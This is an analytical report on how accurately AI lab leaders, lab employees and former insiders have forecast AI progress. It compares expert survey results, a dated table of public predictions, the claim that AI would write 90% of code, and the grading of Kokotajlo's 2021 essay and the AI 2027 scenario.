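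Even if 23% were a true probability, it would not measure the gap between experts and lab leaders very well, because the rapid scenario combines several achievements. A forecaster who expects AI to outperform every software engineer by 2030, but not to cure cancers on its own, could choose "moderate" and still agree with much of what the lab leaders say.

### Similar views of AI, different views of the economy

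The panel answered a shortened version of the economic survey by Karger and colleagues. The full version ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Its scenarios describe AI's abilities in 2030, whether or not companies have adopted them. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

The scenarios differ in how much freelance programming AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of the jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, and robots can also help in any home or factory. So an engineer who expects AI to take over programming but thinks robots will lag behind has a reason to hesitate before choosing "rapid".

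In the survey's main results, the 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers form one group. The first three columns below give the average probability of each scenario. The last two give the median forecast of annual US economic growth in 2045–2049, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming the rapid scenario has happened by 2030.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth, everything considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid |
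|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company and policy staff | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, AI company and policy staff gave the rapid scenario a 16% chance, only two percentage points more than economists did, and the public gave it a higher chance than either group. Industry staff alone may have been somewhat more confident. If the policy researchers averaged 14%, like the economists, the industry staff would have averaged about 18%. If the policy researchers averaged 5%, the industry average would have been about 26%, still far below the confidence of the boldest lab leaders.

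The two groups differed more clearly in the reasons they wrote for their forecasts. In explaining their productivity forecasts, industry staff and superforecasters mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did, so the industry staff who took part were not simply promoting their products. Policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble in explaining their growth forecasts.

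All the groups expected the economy to grow by about 2.4% or 2.5% a year up to 2030. They disagreed much more about growth by mid-century if AI became extremely capable. For that scenario, AI company and policy staff gave a median forecast of 5.3% a year, compared with 3.5% for economists. The staff also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from about 3% to 10%.

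The same disagreement appeared when the panel answered the shortened survey. In the scenario of rapid AI progress, the median growth forecast for mid-century was 6.0% among industry and policy staff, 4.0% among economists and 3.4% among superforecasters. Computer scientists, many of them professors, forecast 5.5%, which suggests that the disagreement has more to do with technical training than with working at a company. However, computer scientists gave rapid progress a median probability of only 15%, compared with 20% for economists and 23% for industry and policy staff.

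Economists said they forecast lower growth partly because companies need time to adopt new technology, infrastructure is in short supply, and earlier inventions were slow to raise growth. Lab employees have no obvious advantage in judging how quickly hospitals, builders and shops will adopt AI.

Karger and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about economic growth comes from not knowing whether AI progress will be rapid. They calculated total uncertainty by adding each expert's own uncertainty to the disagreement among experts. For economists and AI company and policy staff together, the speed of AI progress accounted for less than 5% of the total uncertainty about mid-century growth. Most of the rest was uncertainty about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI progress.

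By this calculation, an insider who knew exactly how fast AI would improve would still be unable to answer most of the economic question. But the researchers capped growth forecasts at 10% a year to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the result. Some experts expected much faster growth, so the cap reduces the influence of those who think very capable AI would change the economy most.

### Do only the leaders stand apart?

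Staff and leaders can be compared more directly on unemployment than on the scenarios. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the economic survey, the median forecast for 2030 among AI company and policy staff was 4.8%, and they typically gave about a one-in-ten chance of a rate above 8.3%. Even assuming rapid AI progress, their median was 7%, with about a one-in-ten chance of a rate above 10.8%.

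Amodei said only that this could happen, so he may not have thought it the most likely outcome. Still, the typical participant from an AI company or policy institute evidently found it much less plausible than he did.

One explanation is that employees think much like other experts and only the leaders' views differ. Two surveys that recruited people differently support this, as neither found a large difference between AI company staff and everyone else on how fast AI will improve. Leaders also have reasons, good and bad, to sound more confident than their staff, because they see more of the company and deal with investors.

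The contrast may also look larger than it is because it compares a few prominent people with the middle of a large group. A quarter of the panel's experts gave the rapid scenario a probability of 30% or more. If reporters quoted only the four of the 339 who expected the fastest progress, the panel might sound much like the lab leaders. A fair comparison would need the leaders' answers to the same questions, including their probabilities for the slow scenario.

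Alternatively, the surveys may have missed the most confident insiders. The economic survey had even more trouble recruiting from industry than the panel did. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, some of them to the same people, and 30 people completed the survey. That is 1.4% of invitations, compared with 4.5% for policy researchers. A well-paid engineer who believes that the next two years of AI research will be the most important in history may not want to spend a day on a survey for $100 an hour.

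Small samples can also miss a minority. Suppose one lab employee in twenty is convinced that AI will transform the world by 2028. A random sample of 20 lab employees would include none of them about 36% of the time. If it did include one, that person's answer would barely affect the median. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote in similar terms, but the letter doesn't show how common such views are inside the labs.

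The surveys make it unlikely that AI company staff in general expect a radically different future from other experts, but they provide much less evidence about staff at the few labs that train the most capable models. A prediction by a lab's chief executive should therefore count as one well-informed person's opinion, unless there is separate evidence that the lab's staff agree.

Private information could still be useful even though lab employees and other experts made similar forecasts. Buck estimates that employees have a lead of about 2.5 months, but most of the panel's questions were about 2027, 2030 or 2040, too far ahead for that lead to make much difference. To detect it, researchers would have to ask both groups about the next few months, when an employee may already have used the model that will determine the answer.

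## How accurate have the predictions of lab leaders been?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made four forecasts in a public interview on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. He also expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years, and was 70 or 80 per cent confident of this.

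Three of those deadlines have passed. Lab leaders make so many public predictions that anyone can check some of them. If private information improves forecasts, the leaders' records are a good place to look for the improvement.

### A dated list

The table covers predictions with a date or period. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his probabilities in a written interview for the online forum LessWrong. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was talking to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his AGI date to Bloomberg Businessweek and made his forecast about "novel insights" in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

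| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 | 2018 and 2028 | Not by 2018; otherwise open | Yes, if people agree on "human-level" |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Roughly |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "probably" during the new presidential term | January 2029 | Open | Only with a definition |
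| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Yes, once someone decides whose code |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Missed, even at Anthropic | Not strictly, because of "may" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic "may" reach its third safety level | End of 2025 | Anthropic adopted that level's safeguards in May 2025 | Not strictly, but it looks like a hit |
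| Anthropic, March 2025 | Nobel-level AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open | Only with an agreed judge |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems with "novel insights" are likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | AI has helped prove new theorems | Loosely, a hit |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI might be five to ten years away | 2030 to 2035 | Open | Only with a definition |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | Not by outsiders |

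Musk's prediction is the clearest miss. Six months after his deadline, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* only that tasks taking a skilled person days "could come into range this year". Many people can do tasks that take days, so an AI that can't is not smarter than every human in any ordinary sense. In January 2026 Musk moved his date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

None of the dates that Altman, Hassabis and Legg gave for AGI has passed yet. Altman's date and Hassabis's range don't overlap, although both men run leading labs and see their own unreleased models. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Hassabis's requires a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. But if private information were enough to determine when AGI will arrive, their predictions should be closer together.

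Legg's forecast is the oldest and the best specified. His 10% for 2018 has a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent, but anyone who gives 10% to an event that doesn't happen gets the same score. In 2023 he repeated his forecast of 50% for 2028. That date once looked eccentric and is now near the middle of lab leaders' forecasts, but it is too early to credit him for it.

Amodei's forecast about safety levels was fairly accurate. Anthropic ranks its models by how dangerous they could be, and he described third-level models as ones that could let an unskilled person do things that now require a PhD in virology. Two months later, the company applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The forecast was easy for him to make because he had seen the test results for the previous model, which he said was "getting there", and his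 own company would decide when to apply the new safeguards.

Altman's forecast of novel insights was easy in a different way because, loosely interpreted, it had already come true. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better way to multiply certain matrices. The forecast was still a good one under a stricter interpretation, given what AI did in mathematics in late 2026.

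OpenAI's research intern was a goal as well as a forecast, and the company could put more staff and chips on the project if it fell behind. When Altman announced the goal, he warned that OpenAI might totally fail to meet it. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so outsiders can conclude little more than that it met its own standard on time.

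### Did AI write 90% of the code?

When asked about jobs in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that programming was one of the areas where AI was improving fastest, and that "in three to six months" we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The later end of that range was 10 September 2025.

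That month Amodei estimated that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that his own prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the stronger claim.

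Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only Anthropic's code. From public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, he concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines (those accepted into the shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but something like 50% across the company. He thought the AI-written share of all useful code, including single-use scripts, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

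Greenblatt's 50% is an outsider's estimate, and Anthropic had published no figure he could check it against. An Anthropic employee had claimed at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. If Greenblatt is right, that employee was badly wrong about a present fact at their own workplace, which took no forecasting to know.

Greenblatt also tried to measure how bad the forecast was. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei saw a 50% chance of the event within about 4.5 months, which might mean a 65% chance within six. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail, and guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, which means giving a little more than twice the probability to what happened. He now expected AI to reach 90% between nine and fifteen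 months after the interview.

Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the interview. In a footnote, the company explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because it can't trace all of Claude's work and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

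Whether the lines from those other tools count could change the result of Amodei's test. Suppose Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, automatic tools produced 10, and people typed 8. Claude's share of all lines is 82%, which fails the test, but its share of the lines written by Claude or a person is 82 out of 90, or 91%, which passes.

His words could also have applied to software companies in general, or to everyone who programs. Several sources measure this, though they count different things:

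- Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, gives the share of new code at Google that AI generated and engineers approved.
- DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies. DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work. The website Lenz quotes the company's figure for the end of 2025.
- *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examines 5,682 code repositories behind widely used open-source packages. It counts only changes that carry an explicit sign of AI help, so the true share must be higher.

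| Whose code | What counts | Near the deadline | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% (October 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Merged lines, scripts and experiments | Closer to 90% than 50% (October 2025) | 90% or more (leaders' estimate) |
| Google | New code that engineers approved | 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (April 2026) |
| Companies in the DX survey | Developers' own estimates | 22% (end of 2025) | 51.9% (spring 2026) |
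| Widely used open-source packages | Changes with disclosed AI help | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) |

Only the broadest count at Anthropic comes close to 90% near the deadline. The figures in the lower rows depend heavily on the method used. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to recognise AI-written code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They estimated that AI wrote nearly 30% of American code there by the end of 2024, a larger share than DX's developers reported a year later.

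Amodei's prediction did come true for Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, though he is very far from a typical programmer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that by January 2026 Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production and gave the prediction an F, which is fair for the industry as a whole but too harsh for Anthropic.

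At Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was closer than a forecast of no change. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025. If that share rose from 3% to Greenblatt's figure of 50% by October, Amodei's 90% was 40 points too high and a forecast of no change was 47 points too low. By May 2026, the no-change forecast was at least 77 points too low. Amodei was wrong about the date by most of a year, but a reader who dismissed him as a salesman would have been unprepared for what happened at Anthropic. At the companies DX surveyed, the no-change forecast was closer than Amodei's at the end of 2025, but no longer clearly closer by the following summer.

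The audience would have learned little about jobs even from a correct forecast. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader replied that he would be surprised by anything below a fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

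### Nobel-level AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most ambitious forecast exists in several versions. In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave an earliest likely date, writing that what it calls powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it gave an expected date instead, writing that "we expect" such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic credited the forecast on that page to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

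Four days after the submission, Amodei gave his range of two to four years, or March 2027 to March 2029. The company's deadlines from that week were therefore two years apart, and whether it is judged right or wrong could depend on which one is used.

The definition of powerful AI is more stable. The system has to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It must also be able to use every digital tool available to a person working at a computer, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

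As of December 2026, the case is strongest in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

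Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that relied on some mathematics he had not mastered. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and that the Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. These are reasons to hesitate before calling Claude a mathematician who works alone, but they hardly weaken the claim that it can do mathematics at the level of the best people in the field.

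That evidence covers only one discipline, though, not most of them. A computer can check a proof in hours and identify the model's errors, whereas testing a new idea in biology takes months of experiments. In the same late-November survey of AI news, thezvi called AI models "remarkably bad" at writing.

Anthropic seems to have pushed back its early 2027 date for powerful AI. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued "for only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. By August, Anthropic was predicting on its website that powerful AI would arrive "in the next few years", and had lowered the standard from Nobel winners in most disciplines to Nobel winners in "many fields". Greenblatt had worried in 2025 that the company would be slow to admit it if early 2027 began to look wrong.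 Anthropic did revise the forecast in 2026, but neither passage mentions the earlier date or identifies the new forecast as a revision.

The version of the prediction on the web page has a few months left and probably hasn't come true yet. The range of dates Amodei gave in the interview hasn't begun, and the Riemann proof has made it look much more plausible than it did when he gave it.

### Forecasts about their own companies

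Leaders ought to do best on their own companies, but the record is mixed.

In May 2026, according to Clubic, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at a rate that would multiply them about 80-fold in a year. Eighty-fold annual growth is about threefold a quarter ($80^{1/4} \approx 3.0$), and tenfold is about 1.8-fold ($10^{1/4} \approx 1.8$), so by the end of the quarter revenue and usage were about 70% above plan. That is a much smaller error than comparing 80 with 10 suggests, but it is still large over three months for people who could watch sales every day. The plan may also have been cautious, since a company that buys too many chips has to pay for them anyway.

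OpenAI erred in the other direction, as ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than the company had planned. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He has since said that AI agents advanced more slowly than he expected.

Anthropic was too pessimistic, and OpenAI and Meta were too optimistic, so these leaders don't share a habit of exaggerating. In two of the three cases, the error came from customers' behavior, which no lab controls. Managers who forecast earnings also did best when the result depended on decisions inside the company. The lab leaders' successful predictions fit this pattern, because Anthropic decided when to adopt its new safeguards and OpenAI decided what counted as an intern.

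Zuckerberg's case is harder to explain this way. How well Meta's agents work is a technical question about his own products, and he had thousands of engineers to ask. Outsiders did no better at predicting growth, however. The AI Digest's respondents expected only about half the revenue that three leading labs reached in 2025. A fair test would require outsiders and executives to forecast the same company's sales for the same quarter, and nobody seems to have run one.

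### Why a list of quotations is a weak test

Many of these forecasts use undefined terms. In November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past*. If cancer deaths fell by 80% by 2036, his supporters and critics would still disagree about whether he was right. Anthropic's submission to the White House made a more precise but rarely quoted projection, that by 2027 training one frontier model will take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts of power.

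People also choose which predictions to remember after they know the outcome. Suppose a chief executive makes 100 predictions in a year. Of these, 80 are modest and 68 of them come true, while 20 are bold and five of them come true. She is right 73% of the time. A journalist who collects the bold ones will report that she is right 25% of the time, and her press office can list only the predictions that came true. The table above has the same problem, since most of its rows are there because someone found them striking.

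We can't conclude much from a few forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated leader gives a 70% chance to each of five unrelated events, two or fewer of them will happen about 16% of the time. The events here are also related. Amodei's 90% prediction, OpenAI's intern prediction and Zuckerberg's engineer prediction all depended on how fast coding agents improved in 2025 and 2026, so anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong about all three.

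Greenblatt worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making checkable claims. He asked Anthropic for more of these claims about the next three to twelve months, covering which programming tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much faster it will make engineers work. A dozen such predictions a year from each lab would soon be better evidence of its leaders' accuracy than any collection of quotations.

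### Did leaders at least see the direction?

Defenders of the lab leaders concede that the leaders got dates wrong but say they understood where AI was going when most people did not. Amodei made this case himself at the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalled that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and talk like human beings, all of which happened.

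Some of the evidence was written down at the time, so it doesn't depend on recollections, which tend to flatter the person recalling. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Amodei published measurements showing that language models improve smoothly as developers add data, computing power and size. They argued that the improvement would continue for much larger models, and it did. However, they predicted how well models would guess the next word. Expecting this to lead to useful programmers was a further bet, which the measurements did not settle.

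The Riemann proof allows a rough comparison between Amodei and other experts. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, that implies less than 10% by the end of 2026. Amodei gave no probability for this event, but he expected Nobel-level systems in two to four years, so he must have thought it much more likely than that. His general outlook was more accurate here than the experts', but this is a single event, and mathematics is the subject where AI has done best.

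Some of the sceptics were lab leaders too, so the comparison with sceptics favours lab leaders less than it seems to. In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued on a podcast that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots were correctly answering questions of this kind. LeCun was then the chief AI scientist at Meta and had as much access to a big company's research as almost anyone. If we count Amodei's success as evidence that insiders forecast AI better, we should also count LeCun's failure as evidence against it.

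Sceptics have also been right about some dates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that AGI would not arrive that year and that AI agents would remain unreliable. He was right about AGI, and Musk was wrong. Marcus's forecast was more useful for decisions due by the end of 2025, although Amodei's might still prove more useful for planning for 2030.

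In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but almost any result would fall within it for a six-month forecast, such as his prediction that AI would write 90% of code. He also admitted that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code, the work that AI has changed most at his company.

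## How accurate have the predictions of former lab employees been?

Daniel Kokotajlo published one detailed forecast of AI before he worked at OpenAI and another after he left, which gives a rare chance to see whether the job made him a better forecaster. He posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024, and published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025.

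The AI Futures Project, which he founded after leaving, gives his joining date as both early and late 2022 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The 2021 essay predates both.

### What Kokotajlo predicted before OpenAI

Kokotajlo wrote a story about 2022, assumed that it had come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had worked out the obvious next steps for technology that already existed. Developers could train a text-predicting model to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself while solving a problem, then to work alongside other models. He called these groups of models "bureaucracies", and most people now call them agents. He thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

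The table lists some of the essay's main checkable claims. The outcomes come mostly from Collier's interview and *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Kokotajlo's later co-author Scott Alexander.

| Year in the essay | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that people pay to use | ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and a paid version followed in early 2023 |
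| 2023 | Revenue can repay the cost of training within about a year | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US began in late 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
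| 2025 | Developers focus on running models for longer, not on making them bigger | Broadly right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, and the number of users was too low |
| 2026 | Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into political territories | Mostly wrong |

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside assessor picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The predictions were less accurate for later years, with seven of the nine for 2022 fully correct but only seven of the sixteen for 2024.

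The assessor also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). All of Kokotajlo's wrong predictions were rated at least 3. But some of the 35 predictions were very vague, such as "The hype is building". The assessor spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.

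Careful readers can also grade the same prediction differently. One prediction was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The assessor thought it was among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss because developers did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

His technical predictions were generally better than his social ones. He now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also expected developers to train assistants on video games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He admits he never estimated what it would cost for a chatbot to play games with its users.

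Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is famous partly because its predictions turned out well, and nobody has graded a full set of similar stories from that year for comparison. He anticipated the opposite complaint, that reality would diverge from his story, and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that proved more accurate.

*What 2026 looks like* also stops before the most controversial part of his forecast. He wrote in a later comment on the essay that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year. The essay's accuracy up to 2026 is good evidence that he understood how chatbots would develop into agents, but much weaker evidence about what happens next.

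### What changed while he was at OpenAI

The AI Futures Project has also published its members' past median dates for AGI, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving. The project currently defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland is a useful comparison because he is a forecaster who has never worked at a frontier lab.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
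|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The 2070 figure is a rough reconstruction from the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave for 2040.

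Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2070 to 2027. It had already reached 2029 before he joined OpenAI, and he wrote that most of the final two-year shift also came from public information. By April 2026 his median was back at about 2029.

Lifland, an outsider, moved most of the way to Kokotajlo's view, largely because of public evidence. He started out assuming that people in AI were biased towards early dates, but changed his mind after underestimating progress on benchmarks, and later after building his own forecasting models. He also attributes part of the change to spending time around colleagues with shorter timelines. In 2021 his median was 31 years later than Kokotajlo's, and by spring 2026 it was about four years later.

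In February 2025 Kokotajlo in turn moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing.

### How AI 2027 compares with reality so far

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates all its coding around the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Its published summary lists "experience at OpenAI" as one basis for the forecast, along with trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and earlier forecasting successes.

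Only one of the five authors had worked at a frontier lab. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger, and Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had not worked at one either. A reader who trusts the scenario because "OpenAI insiders" wrote it is therefore relying on experience that most of its authors don't have.

The year in the title was also earlier than the authors expected. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the authors described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he thought progress would probably be slower. The scenario could therefore be wrong about AGI arriving in 2027 without the authors' stated forecasts being wrong.

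The authors measure reality against the story by estimating its pace:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{months the story takes to reach a level}}{\text{months reality takes to reach it}}$$

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. The leading company in the story is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The increase took six months instead of two, so it happened at about one third of the predicted pace.

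AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. The results varied a lot:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
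| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the measures. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were roughly on pace. The mean pace across all fifteen is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. This was a sensible way to keep computing power from dominating the result, and it made their own forecast look worse.

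In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own calculations. Some of the rise may come from changes in the grading. The project dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the badly wrong one about SWE-bench Verified, and about late-2025 computing power. It also began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside the companies and outside them.

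In the story, full coding automation arrives about 21 months after April 2025. If the pace stays constant, it would take 21 months divided by the pace to arrive in reality.

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

These dates are within a month or two of the authors' own. The pace may not stay constant, however. In February they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. At a pace of 65%, allowing for this moved the start of the rapid phase from late 2027 to mid-2028.

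The later chapters also depend on AI speeding up AI research, and this was among the measures furthest behind, with a score of 17%. Nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and one of the authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. The low score therefore mostly reflects a mistake about how useful AI was in early 2025, not slow growth since then, but that mistake still concerns the process that drives the rest of the story.

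### Did the authors grade themselves kindly?

In August 2026 the project acknowledged that several of its predictions had been wrong. China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national effort, and the leading American labs were less secure than predicted. The worst quantitative prediction was about how much the public cares about AI. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than the survey results indicated. They may be right, but people rarely look as hard for faults in a measure when it supports their predictions.

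Outsiders have not been harsher than the authors, though. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around October 2025, judged that reality was about a month behind the story after six months. That is about 83% of the predicted pace, which is higher than the authors' own estimate four months later.

The authors' choice of comparison probably affects the result more than any wish to look good. For example, one of their graphs showed the wrong curve for METR's 80% time horizon. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted and 104% as fast as the corrected one. Both figures are correct, so critics and supporters can each quote the one that suits them.

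Some predictions for 2026 have already come true. In the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The leading company in the story is also worth $2.5 trillion, but in September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg.

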